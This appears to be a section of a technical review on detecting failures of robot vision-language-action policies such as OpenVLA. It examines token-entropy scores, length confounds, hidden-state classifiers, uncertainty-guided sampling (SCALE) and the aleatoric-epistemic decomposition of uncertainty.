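Length can affect the window score in two ways. One is purely statistical, because a maximum over more windows can only stay the same or grow. If the scores of separate windows were random draws from one distribution, and a failure had $k$ of them and a success $m$, the highest of all $k+m$ draws would be equally likely to be any of them. The chance that it belongs to the failure is

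$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{k}{k+m}$$

If failures on LIBERO-10 last 520 steps and successes take 260, pure noise would reach an AUROC of 0.67. Tang and colleagues' window alone reaches 0.699 on that suite.

One of their results suggests that this effect is not the main explanation. The highest single-step value also has more chances to be large in a longer rollout, yet it did worse than the plain mean, which had an AUROC of 0.468 on LIBERO-10. Perhaps nearly every rollout reaches a similar peak at some point, so extra steps hardly raise the maximum.

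The other possibility is that a failed robot keeps moving after its mistake. It may spend the remaining steps reaching for a bowl that has rolled away, in scenes that the demonstrations never showed. A long window would capture several seconds of the resulting uncertainty, which would fit the optimizer's selection of windows of 62 to 100 steps. The entropy would then be a real sign of failure, but only after the failure happened.

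Recordings from real robots contain much less of this aftermath. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, the operator stopped failing attempts early, so only 9 to 14% of their frames, about two seconds, came after the failure began. Every monitor in that study reached an AUROC of 1.00 on simulated Spatial rollouts, but the best one on a real task with cups reached 0.70 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.90). The study attributes this difference to how much of each failure the recordings contain. Its monitors use the policy's internal features, but the same reasoning applies to scores from token probabilities.

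Tang and colleagues do not control for rollout length, either by cutting rollouts to a common length or by comparing their score with a baseline that uses only elapsed time. Their AUROCs show that the score differs between completed failures and completed successes, but not how much of that difference existed before the robot failed.

### Comparisons at equal length

One remedy is to cut every rollout at the same step before computing any score. *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) did this for metrics meant to find defective recordings of a robot carrying a bowl. Good recordings lasted about 325 steps and defective ones 500, because the arm kept moving after it dropped the bowl. The total length of the arm's path separated the two with an AUROC of 1.000, which fell to 0.500 after all recordings were cut to 324 steps. In 91% of the defective recordings, the gripper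 had let go before that step, so the cut did not remove the defect from them.

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* applies a similar control to OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. It cuts every rollout to the length of the task's shortest one and takes the highest score in the remaining steps. Five scores based on token probabilities or entropies had AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.56. The test is strict, because the fastest success may finish before many of the failures have begun. Recordings on the real WidowX arm all have 50 steps and need no cut, yet the same five scores still ranged from 0.44 to 0.53. None of the five averages over a window of several seconds, so these results do not refute the window score. A 60-step window would be longer than the WidowX recordings.

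Li and colleagues used two controls. The first scores each rollout over a fixed number of planning steps at the start. The second is a risk set, a term from medical statistics for the subjects still under observation at a given time. At step $t$ it compares only the rollouts that are still running:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_t=P\bigl(s_i(t)>s_j(t)\;\big|\;i\text{ fails},\;j\text{ succeeds},\;T_i,T_j\ge t\bigr)$$

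$s_i(t)$ is the score of rollout $i$ at step $t$. A score that depends only on elapsed time gets exactly 0.5 on this measure because all the rollouts compared have run for the same time.

A study of OpenVLA-OFT did not test token entropy, because the model's standard action head outputs continuous values. It tested four signals that measure how much the policy's actions change, for example when the instruction is reworded or the image is slightly altered. Over the first five planning steps, disagreement between reworded instructions had an AUROC of 0.600, and the other three signals had AUROCs between 0.509 and 0.524. In the risk-set test, which compares only the rollouts still running at each step, the other three became informative from about the eighth planning step, and two of them reached AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79 from about the twelfth. By then only 85 to 175 of the 500 rollouts remained,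 and the successes among them were unusually slow. The late values therefore measure how well the signals separate failures from slow successes, which is harder than the usual comparison but is based on less data.

Applying either test to the window score would show how much of its advantage remains. Both tests need only the recorded entropies and rollout lengths, so no new rollouts would be required.

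### From a rollout score to a live alarm

The mean over a complete rollout is available only at the end, so it cannot serve as a live alarm, but the window score can. A monitor keeps the latest $w$ entropies and raises an alarm when their mean first exceeds the threshold. A completed rollout's final window score exceeds the threshold exactly when this alarm would have gone off during the rollout, so the accuracies in Tang and colleagues' table also hold for a live alarm with the same threshold. Those accuracies do not account for when the alarm comes, so an alarm at step 210 of 220 counts as much as one at step 95.

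The window also delays the alarm. With the settings tuned on Spatial, the first complete window ends at step 93, more than 40% of the way to a 220-step limit. In the spike example, a 60-step window with a threshold of 0.7 would raise the alarm at the 13th step of the spike. The mean over a 100-step window would reach only 0.70 at the end of the spike, so it would not exceed the threshold.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, tested the maximum and average of token entropy and of negative log-probability as live failure alarms for OpenVLA on LIBERO-10. They used a time-varying conformal threshold, as *SAFE* does, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. All four scores got between 0.49 and 0.53, where random alarms get 0.5, both on the tasks used to tune the thresholds and on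 new ones. They did not test token entropy over a window of several seconds.

A threshold may also fail when conditions change. Li and colleagues set a threshold for their disagreement signal so that 10% of planning steps should exceed it. When they transferred the threshold between Spatial and Object, 39% of steps exceeded it, and half of all rollouts triggered an alarm.

Zollo and Zemel sketch an alarm that stops the robot when its confidence is among the lowest 10% for that point in the task and the gripper is close to an object or touching it. They illustrate the rule with attempts to put a wine bottle on a rack. In one, confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, and the robot later knocked the bottle over. The rule might have stopped it before contact. In another, confidence was low at the start, when nothing was within reach, and the robot went on to succeed.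 The rule would also have raised a false alarm in a successful attempt where confidence fell below the threshold during the grasp.

These examples are hand-picked. The threshold also depends on percent completion, so a working version would need to estimate progress during the task. Zollo and Zemel suggest using elapsed steps, the expected duration, or a system that recognizes the current phase from the camera image. Elapsed steps are the easiest to obtain, but an alarm based on them would need to be compared with one that uses elapsed time alone.

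## How well token scores separate failures from successes

Token scores need no training and no extra passes through the network, so they add almost no computation. *SAFE* and Park et al. each compared them, on the same rollouts, with signals that need more computation. For OpenVLA, token scores separated failures from successes at about chance level in both comparisons.

### Token scores and their rivals in *SAFE*

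*SAFE* tested OpenVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST on the ten LIBERO-10 tasks, with 50 rollouts per task for each policy. OpenVLA succeeded in 53.7% of its rollouts and $\pi_0$-FAST in 60.2%. Three randomly chosen tasks were held out as "unseen". Of each policy's 350 rollouts on the other seven tasks, 210 were used to train the detectors and 140 to test them on "seen" tasks. The results are averages over three such splits. The unseen tasks are new only to the detectors, since both policies had trained on all ten.

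To keep a rollout's length from revealing its outcome, the team cut every rollout at the length of the shortest one for the same task. A rollout's score is the highest value reached up to that point. For most signals, including the token scores, the team also tried a running sum over time and kept whichever version did better on the test rollouts from seen tasks, which makes the results on those tasks slightly optimistic.

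The token scores had three kinds of rival:

- Disagreement among ten actions that the policy samples for the same image, measured by their variance or by the entropy of the clusters they form.
- Distance in feature space. The features are the network's hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers that the last layer computes just before the token probabilities. The score is high when this vector is far from those of successful rollouts and close to those of failed ones.
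- *SAFE*'s own classifier, a two-layer network that turns the hidden state at each step into a number between 0 and 1 and adds these numbers up over time. A variant uses an LSTM, a small network with a memory of earlier steps. Both train in under a minute on rollouts labelled only as successes or failures.

Each cell below gives the AUROC on seen tasks, then on unseen tasks. The last column reports results for $\pi_0$-FAST on 13 tasks with a physical Franka arm, without further training. The team collected 30 successes and 30 failures per task and averaged over five splits.

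| Signal | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO-10 | $\pi_0$-FAST, Franka arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest $-\ln p$ in the action | 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.69 | 0.54 / 0.49 |
| Mean $-\ln p$ | 0.44 / 0.52 | 0.52 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Highest token entropy | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.63 | 0.59 / 0.54 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.45 / 0.50 | 0.51 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.46 |
| Variance of ten samples | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.75 | not tested |
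| Cluster entropy of ten samples | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.81 | not tested |
| Feature distance (cosine) | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.92 / 0.85 | 0.80 / 0.60 |
| Classifier, LSTM | 0.70 / 0.72 | 0.93 / 0.84 | 0.77 / 0.59 |
| Classifier, two-layer network | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.87 / 0.64 |

With 140 or 150 test rollouts, an uninformative score would average 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.05, so none of OpenVLA's eight token results is clearly different from guessing. The best token result, 0.69 for $\pi_0$-FAST on unseen tasks, had a standard deviation of 0.14 across the three splits. The same token score got 0.49 on unseen tasks with the real arm.

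The hidden-state methods also did much worse on new tasks with the real arm, where no method exceeded 0.64. *SAFE* suggests this is because the 13 real tasks are more diverse, so their failures have less in common. With alarm thresholds set on seen tasks, the classifier's false alarm rate on unseen tasks exceeded the chosen rate in three of five benchmarks.

### Why ten samples beat the probabilities they come from

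The variance of ten samples reached 0.65 for OpenVLA, while the token scores stayed near 0.5. This gap is surprising because the policy samples its actions from its own token probabilities. Part of the explanation is that samples can follow branches that a single pass leaves out. If two options for the first token are close in probability, some samples will take the less likely one, and their later tokens will depend on it.

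The other part is probably the gripper. The variance of the gripper command alone had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64 for OpenVLA, almost the same as the variance of all seven dimensions. The two measures also differ by less than 0.001 for $\pi_0$-FAST on unseen tasks. Gripper commands tend to be at one end of their range or the other, so they can dominate the total variance. When Tang and colleagues tuned weights for token entropy, the gripper's weight was also at the top of its range on every suite.

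This suggests using the variance of the gripper command as a score, which would take less compute than sampling. OpenVLA already computes a probability for every gripper bin, so calculating the variance takes only one pass. *SAFE* tests the mean and the maximum over all tokens, but both can obscure the gripper's uncertainty because they combine it with that of the six motion components.

On an RTX 3090 graphics card, $\pi_0$-FAST took 2.2 times as long to generate ten action samples as one, while the classifier added less than a millisecond. The team therefore left repeated sampling out of the tests on the real arm. An alternative score needs only one sample per step and measures how much two successive action chunks disagree about the time steps they share. It reached 0.85 and 0.81 for $\pi_0$-FAST in simulation, but only 0.45 and 0.38 on the Franka arm.

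### The same comparison with live alarms

Park and colleagues ran a similar comparison on LIBERO-10 in their paper on Hide-and-Seek, a detector that also uses hidden states. The table gives balanced accuracies on OpenVLA for the main competing methods and for the best token score in each column, which is still close to chance.

| Signal | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the four token scores | 0.514 | 0.525 |
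| Spread of ten samples (log-determinant of their covariance) | 0.663 | 0.671 |
| Feature distance (cosine) | 0.758 | 0.639 |
| *SAFE*'s classifier, two-layer network | 0.823 | 0.775 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.852 | 0.834 |

*SAFE*'s classifier looks better in Park and colleagues' test than in the original one, where its AUROC was 0.73. Its balanced accuracy of 0.82 at a single fixed threshold would normally imply an AUROC of at least about 0.82. Late alarms may explain part of the gap. Park and colleagues count an alarm at any step of a failed rollout, including steps after every successful attempt has ended, and the classifier's running sum keeps growing during those steps. Its alarms on unseen tasks came, on average, 27% of the rollout's length after the failure had begun, which fits this explanation. Differences in how the two groups extracted the hidden states could also contribute.

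Hide-and-Seek trains an LSTM so that the highest-scoring step of a failed rollout scores above the highest-scoring step of a successful one. On unseen tasks, its alarms came about 2% of the rollout's length before the annotated start of the failure. GPT-5.2 made the annotations, and four human raters agreed with it in 90.7% of their ratings.

Token scores still performed at chance, even though failed rollouts allowed the same extra time for an alarm. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* also found AUROCs close to 0.5 for token scores on LIBERO-10. Both results cover the same policy on the same ten tasks, so they do not show how token scores would perform on other autoregressive models.

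### Token scores and the quality of successful attempts

Token scores did better when Valle and colleagues tested whether uncertainty is lower in a robot's clean successes than in its clumsy ones. They ran each of three models on four tasks, with 500 simulated scenes per task. Two engineers graded every success using written criteria such as hesitation, dropped objects and repeated grasps. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect), and a third expert settled the disagreements.

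The table gives the rank correlation between low mean token entropy and good grades, with the number of successes in brackets.

| Task | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.443 (32) | 0.597 (191) | 0.173 (161) |
| Move one object near another | −0.079 (69) | 0.482 (104) | 0.360 (60) |
| Put one object inside another | −0.620 (9) | 0.547 (42) | −0.084 (72) |
| Stack one object on another | 0.837 (6) | 0.318 (69) | 0.373 (93) |

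SpatialVLA, an autoregressive model, provides the most consistent evidence, with positive correlations on all four tasks. Its correlation on picking up objects is based on 191 successes and has a 95% interval of about 0.50 to 0.68. OpenVLA's correlation of 0.443 is based on 32 successes, so its interval is roughly 0.11 to 0.69. OpenVLA's correlations for the last two tasks are based on nine and six successes and are mostly noise.

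The lack of correlation when OpenVLA moved objects is harder to dismiss, because 69 of those attempts succeeded. The engineers gave a low grade whenever the object ended up in the wrong orientation, an error that token scores might not reflect. But removing those cases only changed the correlation for the highest probability from −0.094 to 0.069.

For OpenVLA picking up objects, a measure of how abruptly the commanded orientation changed had a correlation of 0.579 with the grades, higher than any token score. This measure does not use token probabilities. Jerky commands and spread-out probabilities may both reflect uncertainty in the model.

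These correlations cannot show whether uncertainty separates successes from failures, because they include only successes. They leave out, for example, attempts in which the robot confidently grasps the wrong object. Valle and colleagues also compared successes with failures, and the measure that best separated them was how steadily the gripper approached the object and its destination. That measure requires the objects' exact positions, which are available in a simulator but which a real robot would have to estimate.

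### Reconciling 0.845 with chance

Tang and colleagues' AUROC of 0.845 for mean token entropy seems to contradict the results above, but it comes from a different LIBERO suite.

| Study | Suite | Combination over time | Rollout length | Result for mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Spatial | Mean of all steps | Full | AUROC 0.845 |
| Tang and colleagues | LIBERO-10 | Mean of all steps | Full | AUROC 0.468 |
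| *SAFE* | LIBERO-10 | Highest value or running sum | Cut to the task's shortest | AUROC 0.45 seen, 0.50 unseen |
| Park and colleagues | LIBERO-10 | Alarm at any step | Full | Balanced accuracy 0.513 seen, 0.491 unseen |

On LIBERO-10, all three studies found that mean token entropy is uninformative. The real question is therefore why it works on Spatial.

**Difficulty of the suite.** OpenVLA fails more often on LIBERO-10 than on Spatial, but failure rates cannot fully explain why AUROC differs between suites. In Tang and colleagues' rollouts, OpenVLA succeeded at similar rates on Goal (76%) and Spatial (80%), but the AUROC was 0.641 on Goal and 0.845 on Spatial.

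Pooling the tasks may matter more, since a score that only identifies the hardest task can do well on a whole suite. If all 50 rollouts failed on one task and 5 of 50 failed on each of the other nine, that score would have an AUROC of 0.76. Separate AUROCs for each task would show whether this happened on Spatial.

**Seen and unseen tasks.** The distinction between seen and unseen tasks matters for trained detectors, which can overfit to the tasks they train on. With a token score, only the choice between a peak and a running sum can be overfit. The difference between its seen and unseen columns in the *SAFE* results therefore mostly reflects which three tasks the team held out. The choice of held-out tasks probably explains why $\pi_0$-FAST's token scores varied so much between splits.

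**Tokenizer.** Token scores did somewhat better for $\pi_0$-FAST than for OpenVLA on unseen tasks, and the FAST tokenizer may be one reason. FAST needs more tokens for abrupt movements, which gives more chances for a very low-probability token and tends to raise the highest $-\ln p$. According to *SAFE*, $\pi_0$-FAST usually fails on LIBERO by producing unstable actions that move the arm out of the camera's view, while OpenVLA usually freezes or shakes in place. The two policies also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the tokenizer's effect.

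For rollouts of the same length, a running sum of token scores gives the same ranking as the mean, so *SAFE* effectively tested peaks and means. It did not test a window of several seconds, which did better than either in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

**Episode length.** Complete rollouts, like Tang and colleagues', include what happens after each failure, while rollouts cut short, like *SAFE*'s, may end before the failure begins. In Park and colleagues' data, OpenVLA's failures began on average 40% of the way through the rollout, or at about step 210 with a 520-step limit. If a task's fastest success took fewer steps than that, many failures would begin after the cut. But the hidden-state classifier reached 0.73 on the same shortened rollouts, so they contained some evidence of failure that the token scores did not capture.

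### Why hidden states can contain more

Apart from a final normalization, the network multiplies the last layer's hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to get the logits. The logits determine the token probabilities $p$ and their entropy $H$.

In OpenVLA's language model, the hidden state $h$ has 4,096 components, while an action dimension has only 256 bins. At least $4096-256=3840$ independent directions in $h$ have no effect on the logits of those bins. If the network represents "the gripper is empty" along one of these directions, that information doesn't affect the action probabilities, even though it is in the hidden state.

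*SAFE* describes a rollout in which OpenVLA missed its grasp and carried on to the placing movement anyway. Token scores could miss this kind of failure, because the model may give the same command with the same probabilities whether the arm is carrying a bowl or nothing, although the camera images differ. SAFE's classifier raised an alarm in this rollout.

Each step of the calculation can only lose information about the outcome $y$. If $I$ denotes mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, then

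$$I(y;H)\le I(y;p)\le I(y;h)$$

The inequality does not determine how much information is lost, or whether a detector can find what remains. The last layer may also discard information that isn't needed to predict the next token. Park and colleagues trained their detector separately on each of OpenVLA's 32 layers and found that layers 20 to 31 were generally better than the early ones. The good layers differed by only about three percentage points, and averaging all layers worked as well as using the best single one. The information therefore does not seem to be concentrated in the last layer or any other.

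Part of the classifier's advantage in this comparison may come from training on labelled failures and not from the hidden state, because the token scores are fixed formulas that use no labels. A fairer test would train the same kind of detector on token probabilities, as *INSIGHT* and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* do. A detector's memory also matters. In Park and colleagues' test on OpenVLA, a network that scored each step alone had a balanced accuracy of 0.765, compared with 0.843 for the LSTM, which also uses earlier steps.

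### Acting on uncertainty with SCALE

Token uncertainty might help a robot even if it cannot predict failures. *SCALE* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) uses it to adjust an autoregressive policy's action sampling and visual attention, with no additional training and only one pass per step. When the policy is uncertain about a token, the method samples that token more randomly instead of always taking the most likely one. When uncertainty rises above its recent average, the vision encoder spreads its attention more widely over the next image.

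Their uncertainty measure compares the distribution $p$ with two extremes, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. One extreme, $q^{\text{low}}$, puts almost all the probability, $1-\epsilon$, on the most likely token and divides the rest equally. The other, $q^{\text{high}}$, gives all $V$ tokens the same probability:

$$u=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q^{\text{low}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q^{\text{high}})$$

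Choi and colleagues argue that $u$ captures both the spread of the distribution and the commitment to the top choice. However, the entropy of $p$ appears in both terms and cancels. Inserting the definitions leaves

$$u=(1-p_{(1)})\,\ln\frac{(1-\epsilon)(V-1)}{\epsilon}-\ln V-\ln(1-\epsilon)$$

where $p_{(1)}$ is the highest probability. The measure depends on nothing else, so it ranks tokens exactly as $1-p_{(1)}$ does. Averaged over an action, it ranks actions exactly as the mean of the highest probabilities does. As a failure score, it could not separate failures from successes any better than that mean.

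The sampling temperature, which controls randomness, is a maximum value multiplied by $\sigma(u)$. With illustrative values of 256 tokens and $\epsilon=0.01$, $\sigma(u)$ is 0.01 when the top token has a probability of 0.9, 0.39 at 0.5, and 0.83 at 0.3. The policy therefore stays close to its most likely action until the top probability falls to around one half.

On LIBERO-10, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 52.7% to 63.3%, and its average over the four suites rose from 75.7% to 81.5%. The average for $\pi_0$-FAST rose from 91.2% to 93.0%. Choi and colleagues chose their settings using LIBERO-10, so OpenVLA's gains of 3 to 5 percentage points on the other three suites are a better guide to the usual effect.

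On a real UR10e arm, OpenVLA's success rate rose from 36.1% to 55.6% on three familiar tasks. Each method had 24 attempts per task, so the 19.5-point gain has a standard error of about 8 points. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

These results show that adding randomness at the right moments can help a policy, but they are weaker evidence that token uncertainty identifies those moments. When Choi and colleagues used ordinary entropy in the same method, the success rate on LIBERO-10 was 55.4%. Sampling from the 40 most likely tokens at a fixed temperature, with no measure of uncertainty, gave 55.2%. Using the highest token probability in the method gave 56.0%. That probability contains the same information as $u$, so the advantage of $u$ must come from how the method scales it. A control that applied the same temperatures at randomly chosen steps would show how much the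 timing matters.

SCALE's gains also don't imply that uncertainty is higher in failed rollouts. OpenVLA often fails by freezing, and a random movement could free it even if the policy was no more uncertain than in a successful rollout. SCALE can do little when a policy is confidently wrong, because the temperature stays near zero and the robot takes its usual action. OpenVLA failed every rollout in the LIBERO-Pro variant that swaps object positions, with or without SCALE.

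## Demonstrations with several good actions raise entropy without raising risk

Token entropy separates failures from successes poorly, perhaps partly because it also rises where several actions would work. Demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left or the right, take a mug from the side or from above, and sometimes pause before they move. Cross-entropy training fits the policy to the frequencies of these choices, so even a perfectly trained policy has higher entropy wherever the demonstrators' behaviour varied.

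Suppose demonstrators grasp a mug in three equally common ways, and each way always works. If each grasp begins with a different action bin, the first action token has an entropy of at least $\ln 3=1.10$ nats, although there is no risk. When the same people push a plug into a socket, they may all make nearly the same movement, so the entropy is close to zero even though an error of a millimetre can ruin the attempt. An alarm based on entropy would therefore go off for the mug but not for the plug.

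If the options do not overlap, option $z$ has probability $w_z$, and the movements within it have entropy $H_z$, the total entropy is

$$H=-\sum_z w_z\ln w_z+\sum_z w_z H_z$$

The first term comes from the choice between options, and the second from imprecision within each option. Three equally likely, sharp grasps give 1.10 + 0 nats, while a single grasp spread evenly over 20 bins gives 0 + 3.00. Only the second term is a sign that the robot may miss, but token entropy is the sum of both.

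### Separating choice from disagreement

Uncertainty that remains because several actions are plausible in the data is called aleatoric, and more demonstrations do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and shrinks with relevant new data. The usual way to separate them is to compare several models that fit the same demonstrations. Let $p_1,\dots,p_M$ be their distributions for one token and $\bar p$ the average of these distributions. Then

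$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H[p_m]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information between the action and the identity of the model, meaning how much the choice of model reveals about the action. It equals the average divergence of each model from the group:

$$I=\frac1M\sum_{m}\sum_k p_m(k)\ln\frac{p_m(k)}{\bar p(k)}$$

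Writing the logarithm as $\ln p_m(k)-\ln\bar p(k)$ turns this into the total entropy minus the average entropy, which is the first equation rearranged. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) traces the identity to a 1965 work on information theory and describes this decomposition as standard for active learning and for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

The table works through it for two models that choose between left and right.

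| Model A (left / right) | Model B (left / right) | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, both models split their probability evenly between the two directions, which suggests that people go both ways and either way is probably fine. In the second, each model puts all its probability on a different direction, which suggests that the demonstrations do not determine what to do here. The total entropy is 0.69 nats in both rows. In the last row, both models predict left, and all three numbers are zero even if the left side is blocked, because the decomposition cannot detect a mistake that both models share.

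A single forward pass of one policy yields one distribution, which doesn't show whether another policy trained on the same data would produce a similar one. An even split could accurately summarize the demonstrations or be a guess in an unfamiliar scene. If the policy is one of the two contradictory models, its entropy is zero and doesn't reveal the disagreement. Estimating the second term therefore requires more than one model, or an approximation such as randomly perturbed copies of the same policy.

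### Evidence from robot policies

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, a detector designed around this problem. The paper observes that the alternatives in demonstrations are usually discrete, such as picking up object A or object B, so each sampled action in a successful rollout should clearly belong to one of them. FIPER uses the entropy of the sampled positions rather than their variance, because variance is large when two options are far apart, even if each is sharply defined.

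The developers compared this entropy with STAC, an earlier score that measures how much two successive predictions diverge over the time steps they share. They report that STAC typically assigns high uncertainty when the policy settles on one option. The entropy score had higher balanced accuracy in three tasks that allow many solutions: 0.65 versus 0.48 for sorting blocks, 0.73 versus 0.66 for stacking them, and 0.82 versus 0.67 for folding a rope. The two tied at 0.71 for pushing a T-shaped block, and STAC was better for pushing a chair (0.88 versus 0.80).

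Entropy reduces the problem but does not remove it. In the stacking task, a robot can arrange three blocks in six orders, which can add as much as $\ln 6=1.79$ nats of entropy when it chooses. FIPER notes that varied demonstrations can temporarily raise action uncertainty in successful rollouts, so it raises an alarm only when a second detector also finds the camera images unfamiliar. In one comparison, this rule caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successes, whereas an alarm from either detector alone caught every failure but flagged 95% of successes. All of these policies used diffusion or flow matching, so the results may not transfer to token probabilities.

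For OpenVLA, the best evidence is the brief entropy spikes that Tang and colleagues found in successful rollouts. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* attributes them to "benign noise or non-critical micro-adjustments", but Tang and colleagues did not check whether the demonstrators' movements also varied more at those moments. Researchers could test this directly with LIBERO's demonstrations by measuring how much the actions differ at comparable points of a task and correlating that with token entropy. Neither Tang and colleagues nor FIPER's developers ran such a test.

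Two other studies suggest opposite patterns in where uncertainty is high. To make robots work faster, *DemoSpeedup* (2025) trains a policy on demonstrations, samples many action chunks for each recorded frame, and estimates their entropy. It treats high-entropy segments as needing little precision and speeds them up. *Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) shows a LIBERO-10 rollout in which the predicted range of actions was narrower at some moments of transport and wider during grasping and placing. This is a single rollout, but if it is typical, high uncertainty can mark the stages that need precision. People may take different routes through free space and also make different small corrections at contact, so high entropy alone does not show whether a stage is risky.

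*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* found that, across tasks, disagreement between two policies tracked failure far better than entropy did. This repeated an earlier test in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026), which found a similar gap on SmolVLA, a small flow-matching model, with rank correlations of 0.71 for disagreement and 0.10 for entropy. Both studies used the entropy of language tokens, which do not encode the executed movements. In the later study, counting each task's demonstrations gave a correlation of 0.82, so disagreement may mostly reflect which tasks the policy had trained on.

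### Does choosing the most likely token make the choice harmless?

OpenVLA uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely bin for each token. If the left and right routes around an obstacle are equally good, greedy decoding picks one, and later tokens depend on that choice, so the whole command can still be coherent. A policy that averages the two routes may steer into the obstacle.

*Quantile Head for Vision-Language-Action Models* tests a policy that predicts a range for each action value and normally executes the median. Without an obstacle, the median succeeded in every attempt, and sampling from the range succeeded in 92 to 95%. With an obstacle, the median never succeeded, while sampling succeeded in 6 or 13% of attempts, depending on the sampling rule. Averaging between two routes could explain the median's failure, but not fully, because a flow-matching policy also failed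 every time.

A robot choosing at random among equally good options should do no harm. Choi and colleagues tested this indirectly when they tuned ordinary sampling as a baseline for SCALE. OpenVLA averaged 75.7% over the four LIBERO suites with greedy decoding and 76.2 to 77.2% with sampling, across a wide range of settings. *Verifier-free Test-Time Sampling for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports similarly small differences between greedy decoding and a single sample, with success rates of 28.5% and 27.6% in one comparison and 42.7% and 43.8% in another. These results are consistent with much of the entropy reflecting harmless variation, but they would look the same if most tokens had probabilities near 1.

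Greedy decoding does harm when one option is to wait. Suppose demonstrators pause in 20% of the recordings of a situation and move in the other 80%, at speeds spread evenly over ten bins. Each movement bin has a probability of 0.08 and the no-movement bin has 0.20, so greedy decoding picks the pause. A demonstrator would start moving again after a step or two. But the robot has not moved, so the next image is the same, and OpenVLA, which uses no earlier images, picks the pause again. The robot may never start moving, whereas sampling would give it an 80% chance of moving at each step. This could contribute to the freezing that *SAFE* observed in OpenVLA. The entropy in this example is 2.34 nats, so a high entropy would correctly warn of a failure.

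Real policies that stall often look more certain than this. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) studied idling, in which robots stop making progress and only make tiny movements. In a real connector-insertion task, 90% of the base policy's failures included idling. The predicted actions varied less during idling than at other times, which supports the explanation that the policy was repeating one ineffective action rather than switching rapidly between different ones. An alarm that triggers when predicted actions vary widely would miss these failures.

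Hesitation between two plans is a different problem. *IntentVLA* (2026) describes policies that sample a new action chunk every few steps. Each chunk can be reasonable alone, but one may follow the plan to go left and the next the plan to go right. If the policy samples the two chunks independently, with probabilities $p_t(z)$ and $p_{t+r}(z)$ for plan $z$, the chance that they follow different plans is

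$$P(\text{switch})=1-\sum_z p_t(z)\,p_{t+r}(z)$$

If two plans are equally likely at both steps, sampling has a 50% chance of switching between them, and with probabilities of 90% and 10% the chance is 18%. Greedy decoding switches less often, because it changes plan only when the other plan becomes more likely. But when the probabilities are 51% and 49%, a slight change in the image is enough to switch the plan.

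Once the arm has moved left, the image resembles demonstrations that went left, and most of those continued left, so the policy often keeps to its first choice. The entropy then rises briefly at the fork and falls again, which would look like the benign spikes in successful rollouts. The policy is more likely to switch plans when the image does not show the earlier choice, for example when the place to put an object depends on where the robot picked it up. *IntentVLA* gives the policy recent images as well as the current one, which makes successive chunks less likely to follow different plans.

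### Objections to the aleatoric-epistemic split

Training can lead policies to prefer different actions even when those actions are equally good. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained ten diffusion policies to rotate a T-shaped block by 180 degrees. Clockwise and counterclockwise pushes work equally well, and every training batch contained equal numbers of both. Each policy still favored one direction, which differed between training runs. On average, a policy chose its preferred direction in 97.6% of rollouts, and eight of the ten never chose the other in 50 attempts.

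Two such policies with opposite preferences would be a real example of the table's second row. If each chose its direction 97.6% of the time, the total entropy would be 0.69 nats and the mutual information 0.58, so the formula would label 84% of the uncertainty epistemic. More demonstrations would not help, because the data already contain both directions equally. Zhang and colleagues trace the collapse to how diffusion training pairs actions with random noise, and they recovered much of the lost variety with a different pairing. A token policy may not share this weakness, because it learns the probability of each bin directly, but the result shows that models can disagree even when no data are missing.

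The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the policy's inputs. If a policy uses a single image, its uncertainty about a carried object's destination is aleatoric, because more demonstrations would not resolve it. That uncertainty can disappear once the policy also receives earlier images. Aleatoric uncertainty is therefore irreducible only for a given set of inputs, and adding a camera or memory might reduce it.

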